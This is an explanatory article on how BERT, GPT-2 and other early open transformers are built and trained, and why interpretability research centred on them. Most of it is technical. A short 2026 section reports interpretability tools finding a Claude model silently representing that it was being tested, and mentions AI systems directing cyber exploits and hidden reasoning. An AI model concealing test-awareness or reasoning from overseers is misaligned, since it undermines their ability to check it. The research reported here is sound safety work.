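# How BERT, GPT-2 and Other Early Pretrained Transformers Became the Standard Subjects of Interpretability and Model Editing

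## How BERT and GPT-2 are built and trained

BERT and GPT-2 are language models, neural networks that assign probabilities to pieces of text. Google published BERT in October 2018, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Both are transformers, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer carries out a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications and a few simpler operations. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions of numbers set during training. Google and OpenAI put these parameters online (OpenAI in stages during 2019), so anyone with a decent computer could run the models, stop them halfway, and inspect or change the numbers inside. Researchers first learned much of what they know about the inner workings of language models by studying BERT, GPT-2 and two later open releases,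 GPT-J and Pythia.

The smallest version of GPT-2, usually called GPT-2 small, is small enough to describe in full. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch*, a programmer's walk-through of the model, uses the prompt "I live in France, and I speak". The model's top prediction for the next word is " French". To make this prediction, the model turns the text into vectors, passes them through twelve blocks with the same structure, and converts the last vector into a score for every possible next piece of text.

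### From text to vectors

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI built the model's vocabulary, the list of these tokens, with a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. After 50,000 merges, and with one marker added for the end of a text, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, reports that plain merging wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". OpenAI therefore blocked merges between letters and punctuation but made an exception for spaces, which is why so many GPT-2 tokens begin with a space.

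The example prompt has eight tokens: "I", " live", " in", " France", ",", " and", " I" and " speak". The walk-through's software puts a start marker in front, which makes nine positions. GPT-2 can handle at most 1,024 positions.

Each token has a row of 768 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix, $W_E$. Each position has a row of the same length in a second table, $W_{pos}$. The model adds the two:

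$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i] + W_{pos}[i]$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and the superscript 0 means that no block has acted yet. The position vector is included because attention compares tokens without regard to their order. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves for this and found that learned vectors, which GPT-2 uses, worked almost equally well.

The result is a 9-by-768 grid of numbers. Each row is the starting value of one position's residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds its output.

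### Inside a block

A block has two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Before each part, the model applies layer normalisation, which rescales a vector $z$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are computed from the 768 numbers in that one vector. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$, also 768 numbers each, are learned during training, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ only prevents division by zero.

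Attention is the one place where information moves between positions. Each block has 12 attention heads, and each head works in 64 dimensions (12 × 64 = 768). A head computes three short vectors for every position, a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)\,W_Q, \qquad k_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)\,W_K, \qquad v_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)\,W_V$$

Each of these matrices has 768 rows and 64 columns. (GPT-2 also adds a learned constant, a bias, to each result; the attention formulas leave the biases out.) The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1:

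$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64}\right)} \qquad \text{for } j \le i$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. A restriction called the causal mask gives later positions a weight of exactly zero, so the position of " live" can draw on "I" and on itself but not on " France". The last position, " speak", can draw on all nine.

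Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product over 64 entries has variance 64, and so a typical size of 8. With scores that large, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one position, and the gradients used for training almost vanish.

Finally the head mixes the values according to the weights and maps the mixture back to 768 dimensions with a fourth matrix, $W_O$, of 64 rows and 768 columns:

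$$h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

Suppose that a head at " speak" gave " France" a weight of 0.7. Then the value vector of " France" would enter the mixture at 70 per cent strength. Interpretability researchers often multiply $W_Q$ with $W_K$ and $W_V$ with $W_O$, because the first pair alone sets the weights and the second pair alone sets what the head copies. The model adds the outputs of all 12 heads to the residual stream:

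$$x_i^{mid} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} h_i^{(h)}$$

The MLP then processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. It expands the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple curve to each number, and shrinks the result back to 768:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W_{in} + b_{in}\big)\,W_{out} + b_{out}$$

The curve, GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle is a neuron, so GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons across its twelve blocks. The block ends by computing another sum, $x_i^{mid} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i^{mid})$, which is the next block's input.

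### From the last vector to a probability

After the twelfth block, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which produces one number per vocabulary entry. These 50,257 numbers are the logits, the scores of the possible next tokens. GPT-2 has no separate unembedding matrix. It reuses the embedding table, turned on its side:

$$z = \mathrm{LN}_f(x^{12})\,W_E^{\top}, \qquad P(\text{next token} = t) = \frac{\exp(z_t)}{\sum_{v}\exp(z_v)}$$

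The logit of " French" is therefore the dot product of the final vector with the embedding of " French". At the position of " speak", this logit is the highest of the 50,257. The other eight positions also produce predictions, each for the token that follows it, but text generation uses only the prediction at the last position. The program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. If it always picks the most likely token, small models soon start repeating themselves. In the walk-through, GPT-2 small continues a paragraph about a snooker tournament by repeating, with small changes, that the tournament took place behind closed doors.

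A single logit means little, since adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Only differences count, and they have an exact meaning:

$$z_a - z_b = \ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

If the logit of " French" exceeds that of " English" by 2, the model gives " French" about 7.4 times the probability of " English". *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) notes that studies of a model's internal mechanisms often measure its behaviour by this logit difference between the right answer and a chosen wrong one.

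### Counting the parameters

These dimensions fix the size of GPT-2 small down to the last number.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, also used for unembedding | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position vectors | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention in 12 blocks | 12 × (4 × 768 × 768 + 4 × 768) | 28,348,416 |
| MLPs in 12 blocks | 12 × (2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768) | 56,669,184 |
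| 25 normalisations | 25 × 2 × 768 | 38,400 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

The attention line has four 768-by-768 matrices per block. Three produce the queries, keys and values for all 12 heads, and the fourth is made up of the heads' output matrices. The blocks have about 85 million parameters in total, two thirds of them in the MLPs. The vocabulary table holds almost a third of the model's parameters.

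The GPT-2 paper lists the small model at 117 million parameters, which OpenAI later corrected to 124 million on the model's code page. Some interpretability software, including the code in *Building GPT-2 From Scratch*, stores the unembedding as a separate matrix, which raises the count to 163 million without changing what the model computes.

### What is different in BERT

BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two sizes, has the same 12 layers, 12 heads, width of 768 and MLP width of 3,072 as GPT-2 small, so its blocks also hold 85 million parameters. Its token and position embeddings add about 23.4 million more, for a vocabulary of only about 30,000 entries and inputs of up to 512 tokens. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives the total as 110 million. BERT-large has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 340 million parameters.

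BERT differs from GPT-2 mainly in having no causal mask, so the sums in its attention formula run over every position instead of stopping at $i$. In the same sentence, BERT's vector for "France", unlike GPT-2's, can use information from the word "speak" to its right.

BERT also normalises at a different point. If $F$ stands for either attention or the MLP, the two update rules are:

$$\text{GPT-2:}\quad x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{BERT:}\quad x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x))$$

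Like the original transformer, BERT normalises the running sum after every addition, which rescales the whole vector. GPT-2 instead normalises before each component, and only the copy that the component takes in, so the running sum itself passes on unchanged. *NormFormer* (2021) reports that normalising first makes training more stable but gives the early layers larger training gradients than the later ones. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), modern models consistently normalise first.

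The two teams also had different uses in mind. Devlin and colleagues designed BERT for further training. A user adds one output layer and briefly trains the whole network on labelled examples, such as questions paired with answers. To handle such pairs, BERT's input can hold two stretches of text with a separator token between them, and a third embedding marks which stretch each token belongs to. The output layer uses the vector of a special token at the front to make predictions about the whole input. Radford and colleagues wanted to know how much GPT-2 could do without further training.

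### The two training objectives

GPT-2 learned by predicting the next token. For a text of $n$ tokens, the quantity that training reduces, the loss, is:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\ln P(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)$$

A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}257$, or about 10.8, while one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. The causal mask lets the model make a prediction at every position in a single run over a text, without access to the token being predicted. Radford and colleagues took their training text from web pages linked on Reddit, keeping those whose links had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval. After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, about 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 gigabytes.

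This objective would not work for BERT. With both sides open to attention, the answer would reach its own position through the other tokens, and the task would be trivial. Devlin and colleagues therefore hid part of the input. Their procedure picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random, and BERT has to recover them:

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\ln P(t_i\mid \tilde{t}\,)$$

$M$ is the set of chosen positions and $\tilde{t}$ is the altered text. A chosen token is replaced by a special mask token 80 per cent of the time, replaced by a random token 10 per cent of the time, and left unchanged the other 10 per cent. If the fourth word of "my dog is hairy" is chosen, BERT usually gets "my dog is" followed by the mask, sometimes "my dog is apple", and sometimes the original sentence, and the right answer is always "hairy". The mask token never occurs after training, so a model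 that was useful only at masks would be of little help. With this mixture, BERT might have to predict any token, so training favours a good vector at every position. Only 15 per cent of the tokens supply a training signal, however, and Devlin and colleagues found that BERT learned slightly more slowly than a left-to-right model.

BERT had a second task, next-sentence prediction. Half of the training inputs consist of two consecutive stretches of text, and in the other half the second stretch comes from somewhere else in the corpus. BERT has to tell which is the case, and the final model did so with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. The full training loss is the sum of the two:

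$$L_{\text{BERT}} = L_{\text{masked}} - \ln P(y\mid \tilde{t}\,)$$

where $y$ is the right answer to the second question. The text came from a collection of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), and training passed over it about 40 times.

Both objectives reward learning grammar and facts, though neither includes them explicitly. To put most of the probability on "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model must use the fact that "keys" is plural, even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Almost every sentence contains grammatical patterns like this, so learning them lowers the loss almost everywhere. Facts matter less often, but a model needs one to complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", because grammar alone doesn't determine the answer. BERT can also use clues to the right of the gap, as when a sentence hides the name of a country and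 ends with "whose capital is Paris".

Radford and colleagues extended the argument from facts to whole tasks. Their web text contains passages where a writer quotes a French phrase and then translates it. A model that predicts such passages well has partly learned to translate. They speculated that a large enough model would pick up many tasks in this way. With no task-specific training, their largest model matched or beat three of four baseline systems on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a document. The baselines had trained on more than 127,000 examples.

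### The other models

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, with 12, 24, 36 and 48 blocks and widths of 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600. The same arithmetic as above gives 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million parameters, although older papers often repeat the GPT-2 paper's figures of 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million.

GPT-J is a model of about 6 billion parameters that also predicts the next token. The open research group EleutherAI released it in 2021.

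*Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of next-token prediction models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, for studying how models change with training and size. All were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the suite includes copies of the models saved at different points during training, called checkpoints. *Hidden Holes* (2024), a study of geometric patterns in model activations, used Pythia mainly because of these checkpoints.

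### Basic terms for taking a model apart

Researchers can inspect every number in the forward pass, but a list of numbers does not explain why the model predicted " French". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines the field as reverse engineering a network from its learned weights into algorithms that people can understand, and compares this to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file. The usual goal is to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers identify as carrying out one behaviour. Nanda admits that the term is fuzzy, and papers differ on what counts as a circuit.

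To find out which components matter, researchers change the model's activations, the numbers that it computes on the way from input to output. Let $m(x)$ be some measure of the output for input $x$, such as a logit difference, and let $c$ be a component, such as one attention head. Ablation replaces the component's output with a fixed value $a$ and records how far the measure falls:

$$\text{effect of ablating } c = m(x) - m(x;\ c \leftarrow a)$$

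Ablation replaces a component's output with a value $a$ to see what the component affects. In zero ablation, $a$ is zero. In mean ablation, it is the component's average output over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Some papers also use the term "ablation" when the replacement comes from a different input.

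Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the same model. The researcher runs input $B$, saves the component's output $c(B)$, then runs input $A$ and inserts the saved value:

$$\text{effect of patching } c = m(A;\ c \leftarrow c(B)) - m(A)$$

The model recomputes everything after that point from the mixture. Suppose a mechanic has two cars of the same model, and one will not start. The mechanic can put the working car's battery into the other. If the engine now starts, the battery accounts for the difference between the two.

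Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to explain why patching is more selective than ablation. The activations for this prompt encode, among other things, that the language is English, that the sentence states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation that destroys any of this information may ruin the answer " Rome". A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so a shift from " Rome" towards " Paris" points to components that deal with the landmark. A patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark and changes the language. Researchers repeat the patch for every layer or head and compare the effects. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) puts the procedure into a web page for non-experts. In its example, the user drags an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto the same layer of a prompt about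 the Colosseum, and the predicted city changes from Rome to Paris.

The effect of an intervention can also be measured without a logit difference. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) adds up the probabilities of all continuations that fit an idiom's figurative meaning, does the same for its literal meaning, and records how an intervention changes each total.

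The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Suppose a prompt produces the behaviour under study and a corrupted version of it does not. Copying an activation from the intact run into the corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour breaks, and so whether the activation is necessary. The results can differ if two heads do the same job and either one is enough, because restoring one brings the behaviour back but corrupting only one changes nothing.

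## Why researchers kept returning to the same few models

Ablation and activation patching require researchers to read and change the numbers inside a model, which they can't do through an online service that only takes in and returns text. This ruled out many of the strongest language models of the early 2020s. Among the remaining models, researchers concentrated on BERT, GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia because these had a few practical advantages.

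### Open weights

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, citing the risk that people would misuse the larger ones. The 355-million-parameter version followed in May, the 774-million version on 20 August, and the full 1.5-billion version, usually called GPT-2 XL, on 5 November. By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2's licence, a slightly modified MIT licence, lets anyone run, alter and redistribute the model. Google released BERT under the similarly permissive Apache licence, as EleutherAI did with GPT-J and Pythia.

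GPT-3 followed in 2020, but OpenAI never published its 175 billion parameters. Outsiders could send it prompts through an interface but could not patch an attention head. Few could have run the model anyway, because it takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. GPT-2 small takes up half a gigabyte even at four bytes per parameter.

### Small enough to search, good enough to study

A very small model is easy to search but may do little worth explaining. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) advises newcomers to choose a behaviour the model performs accurately, since poor performance may mean there is no well-defined mechanism to find. GPT-2 small is good enough at grammar and at keeping track of names to meet this condition. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how it picks the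 right name to complete a sentence. They presented the work as filling a gap, because most earlier studies had either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger ones only in outline.

The computation a search requires rises steeply with model size. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output. With 144 heads and 12 MLPs, GPT-2 small has 158 nodes. An edge connects one node's output to a later node's input, and each head has three inputs, for its queries, keys and values.

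| Model | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 158 | 32,491 |
| GPT-2 large | 758 | 810,703 |
| Llama-2 (Meta, 6.5 billion parameters) | 1,058 | 1,592,881 |

Patching every edge separately takes one run of the model per edge. Llama-2 has 49 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, and each run takes about 76 times as much arithmetic, so the full search takes roughly 3,750 times as much computation. Researchers have since found faster approximations, but GPT-2 small is often small enough for them to make the exact measurement.

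Small models also take little compute to retrain. *A Practical Review* describes a 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium from five different random starting points to see whether the same kinds of neurons would appear each time. Nobody does this with a frontier model. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which compares GPT-2 small to the white mouse of biology, examines whether language models learn artificial languages with unnatural rules as easily as real ones. It counts the model's weakness as an advantage, because a much stronger model might memorise the artificial language, which would hide any preference for natural ones.

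### One training objective

BERT, GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia are all base models, trained only to predict text. Developers train chatbots further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, so a mechanism in a chatbot may come from either stage of training. In a base model, a researcher can ask directly how a component helps predict text. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests that this is partly why induction heads became such a successful finding. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, which plainly helps predict the next token.

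Studies of newer models often include both base models and their instruction-trained versions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count characters, uses six such pairs.

### Shared tools and earlier results

Much of the work on GPT-2 uses TransformerLens, a free software library by Neel Nanda. Nanda had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had an internal tool called Garcon, and found little like it after he left. The open software of the time was good for training and running models but offered few ways to look inside them. TransformerLens loads an open model, stores any activation during a run, and lets the user attach functions that edit, remove or replace it. In the library's introduction, *Transformer Lens*, Nanda says the main aim is to keep the time between an idea and its result as short as possible. He adds that a small model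 running in Colab, Google's browser-based programming service, is enough for many important open problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) still describes the library as a key practical tool.

Other groups have published their measurements of these models. In May 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4-written descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. Researchers have also shared sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary, and training a good one takes far more computation than using it. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone look up which passages activate a given neuron or feature.

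Each result also makes the next study easier. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of how GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B handle facts that the prompt contradicts. The original code was public, but it was spread over several branches and needed repair. With the code consolidated and the models available in TransformerLens, the same experiments could also run on Llama 3.1 8B.

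Researchers can also check new methods against earlier results. After Wang and colleagues published their circuit, anyone with an automatic search method could test whether the method found the same heads. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) uses the same name-completion task to test whether features from a sparse autoencoder have any causal effect. But relying on earlier results can preserve their mistakes. Wang and colleagues said that their own tests pointed to gaps in the explanation, so a method that finds a different circuit may still be right.

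### A job for each model

| Model | Main use | What made it suitable |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Probing | A vector for every token that draws on both sides of its context |
| GPT-2 small | Circuits | Few components, reliable simple behaviours |
| GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | Fact editing | Better recall of facts |
| Pythia | Watching mechanisms form | Public training checkpoints |

BERT came out when many researchers were already training probes, small classifiers meant to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) places the best years of this work between 2016 and 2019. So many later studies were about BERT that the field became known as "BERTology".

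Fact editing requires a model that already reproduces the facts to be edited, and GPT-2 small gets many factual prompts wrong. In 2022 Meng and colleagues therefore tested ROME, a method for rewriting single facts, mainly on GPT-2 XL. They tested its successor, MEMIT, on GPT-J and a model with 20 billion parameters. Later researchers kept using these models so that they could compare their scores with earlier results.

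Pythia's checkpoints let researchers follow a mechanism from its first appearance. Trott used them to study heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. He took four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each size and 16 checkpoints from each training run. He ran all 576 saved models on a 2022 Mac laptop. In all four sizes, the heads appeared after around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. In the larger models, they appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger.

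### Where practice stands in 2026

Researchers still study GPT-2. *Darkness Visible* (2026) analyses the neurons of GPT-2 small, mostly those in its last layer. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes replacing every attention and MLP component of GPT-2 with transcoders, networks that imitate a component using a few active features at a time.

Much other work now uses Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights are also public. Larger models now fit on a single graphics card. The character-counting study used twelve models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on one card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Researchers have also moved their tools to newer models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released an improved method for reading out the concepts represented in a model's middle layers, with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

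The companies that build the strongest models can also study the internals of those models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. They applied this method to three Claude models. Before Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three, was released, the descriptions revealed cases in which it represented that it was being tested but did not say so. The team also released versions of the tool for popular open models.

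In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining neural networks piece by piece. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the growing need to investigate incidents, including cyber exploits that AI systems directed at real people and systems.

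Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a turn from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe. GPT-2 small is little help with many of these problems. *From Correlation to Cause* concedes that planning, awareness of being tested and multi-step deception are absent from a model that small.

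### The trouble with studying one model

Trott asks which other models researchers should expect to share a circuit found in GPT-2 small, and what would justify that expectation. A trained model depends on its architecture, starting parameters and training data, and a study of one model holds all three fixed. Trott compares the problem to psychology's long reliance on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

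*Impossible Language Acquisition* takes the optimistic view that results from GPT-2 small transfer easily to most language models because they share its general architecture, which is only one of the three factors. Most work on circuits relies on a more careful assumption, the universality hypothesis. Sawant and Krejčí describe it as the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits, and say that if it were false, the effort to understand language models would be practically hopeless.

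Trott's Pythia results only partly support the hypothesis. The heads he studied formed at similar times in training, but their positions varied even between models that differed only in their random starting point. A head with the same function may therefore appear in another model at a different layer and head number.

Model choice may also have distorted researchers' broader view of neurons. For years most researchers thought that neurons in language models were largely polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that early test models and weak tools had misled the field. OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2's neurons had found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function,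 counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The two figures come from different methods as well as different models, so they do not show how much of the gap is due to GPT-2. Moving to a newer open model does not remove the problem because, as testingthewaters points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether such results apply to models with unpublished architectures.

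### Models built for the purpose

Some researchers prefer to train a model to suit their question. Nanda has argued for using toy language models, transformers with only a few layers, saying that they are far easier to analyze and that some of what they contain also appears in large models. Induction heads are his best example. Researchers at Anthropic first described them in two-layer models without MLPs and later found them in much larger ones.

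*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) uses a one-layer transformer to study connections that look important in the weights but do nothing useful for the model's predictions. Anthropic had seen likely examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but had no trained transformer in which it could identify specific ones and measure their effect.

Researchers can also design a model to be easier to interpret. In 2025 Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each component has few connections and the circuits are compact enough to inspect. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina restricted the activations instead. Their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons per layer, and for each token keeps only the eight strongest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They trained it on TinyStories,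 a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

To test whether the neurons were readable, the researchers had another language model describe each neuron from the passages that activated it most. The model then used the description to sort new passages by whether they activate the neuron. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

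Korznikov and colleagues could then test interpretability methods against a known answer. The output of each MLP is a sum of at most eight known vectors, so a method that works should recover those vectors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a sparse autoencoder averaged 0.47 and a transcoder 0.71. Nobody can run this test on GPT-2 small, because its true features, if it has any, are unknown.

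A toy model designed to be readable may lack whatever makes ordinary models hard to read. A method could do well on eight active neurons and children's stories and still fail on a model trained on the web. Toy models can also make interpretation look harder than it is. Cammarata's examples of early work that made neurons look hopeless include a one-layer model that Anthropic trained for a 2023 study, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

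Korznikov and colleagues partly answered the objection by training an ordinary, dense MLP to imitate their sparse one. Each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons, so they had a network with mixed neurons whose unmixed form they already knew. But this mixing came from compressing a sparse network into a smaller one, and ordinary training may not produce the same kind.

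## What probing and attention maps showed about BERT

In much of the BERTology of 2019 to 2021, researchers trained probes on BERT's vectors or read its attention weights. Both methods were easy to apply because they do not change anything inside the model, but they could not show whether BERT used the information researchers found.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 5 of BERT-base distinguishes nouns from verbs. She freezes the model, so that none of its parameters can change. She then runs it on sentences in which linguists have marked every word's part of speech, and saves the 768 numbers that layer 5 produces for each word. These vectors and labels are the training data for a small classifier, which in the simplest case has one matrix and one bias:

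$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a word's vector at layer $\ell$, and $W$ has one row for each possible label. BERT's weights stay frozen while the classifier is trained. Otherwise, training could rearrange BERT's vectors to suit the task, and the result would be weak evidence of what BERT had learned beforehand. The researcher then tests the classifier on new sentences. If it does well, the vectors contain information about parts of speech in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

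*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used probes to find where BERT represents different kinds of linguistic information. The eight tasks ranged from parts of speech to semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it was labeling, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

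For each task they trained a series of probes. The probe $P^{(\ell)}$ could draw on layer $\ell$ and all the layers below it, and the gain from each extra layer gave an average called the expected layer:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell\ge 1} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell\ge 1} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

If the score in a three-layer model rose from 60 with the plain embeddings to 80, 85 and 90, the gains would be 20, 5 and 5, and the expected layer would be 1.5. As a second measure, Tenney and colleagues had a probe learn how much weight to give each layer.

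Both measures gave the same order in the 24-layer BERT-large, with parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Older language software ran its separate programs in much the same order, which explains the paper's title. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while some kinds of semantic information were spread across nearly the whole network.

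The order holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". Many examples need no context. At layer 0, 89 per cent of the part-of-speech labels were already right.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the findings but disputed the interpretation. They suspected that the distance between the relevant words mattered as well as the type of task. In BERT-base, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities at every range of distances they tested. The order reversed when they compared dependencies spanning nine or more tokens with entities spanning three to five. By varying the mix of distances,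 they could produce 196 different orderings of seven tasks. Coreference links tend to be long, so their late position may partly reflect distance.

A later experiment on GPT-2 small gives only limited support to the layer-by-layer account. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched activations between sentences with different sentiment. As expected, layers 0 to 3 responded to individual positive and negative words. Hatua also expected the effects of context, such as negation and sarcasm, to peak in the middle layers, but they peaked in either the first three layers or the last one. However, sentiment is not one of Tenney and colleagues' tasks, and Hatua measured it with a probe on GPT-2's final layer, which may exaggerate the effect of patches close to that layer.

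### Attention heads that follow grammar

Attention weights seemed easier to interpret than vectors because each weight links two words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five did the same for the next token.

In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to the separator token, which marks the end of a stretch of text. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to this token when its usual function does not apply. For example, one head connects direct objects to their verbs, and at words that are not nouns it mostly attends to the separator. Gradients supported this explanation by showing that changing attention to the separator in layer 5 and later layers had very little effect on BERT's output.

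Clark and colleagues then tested the heads on grammar. In a dependency analysis, every word except the root attaches to another word, as an object attaches to its verb. They treated the word to which a head attended most as that head's prediction, with no additional training, and compared the predictions with annotations of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Their baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

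| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun and modifying noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

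The best heads did far better than the baseline on some relations and barely better on others, and no single head did well at grammar as a whole. Head 5-4 picked a correct earlier mention in 65 per cent of coreference cases, close to the 69 per cent of a simple rule-based system.

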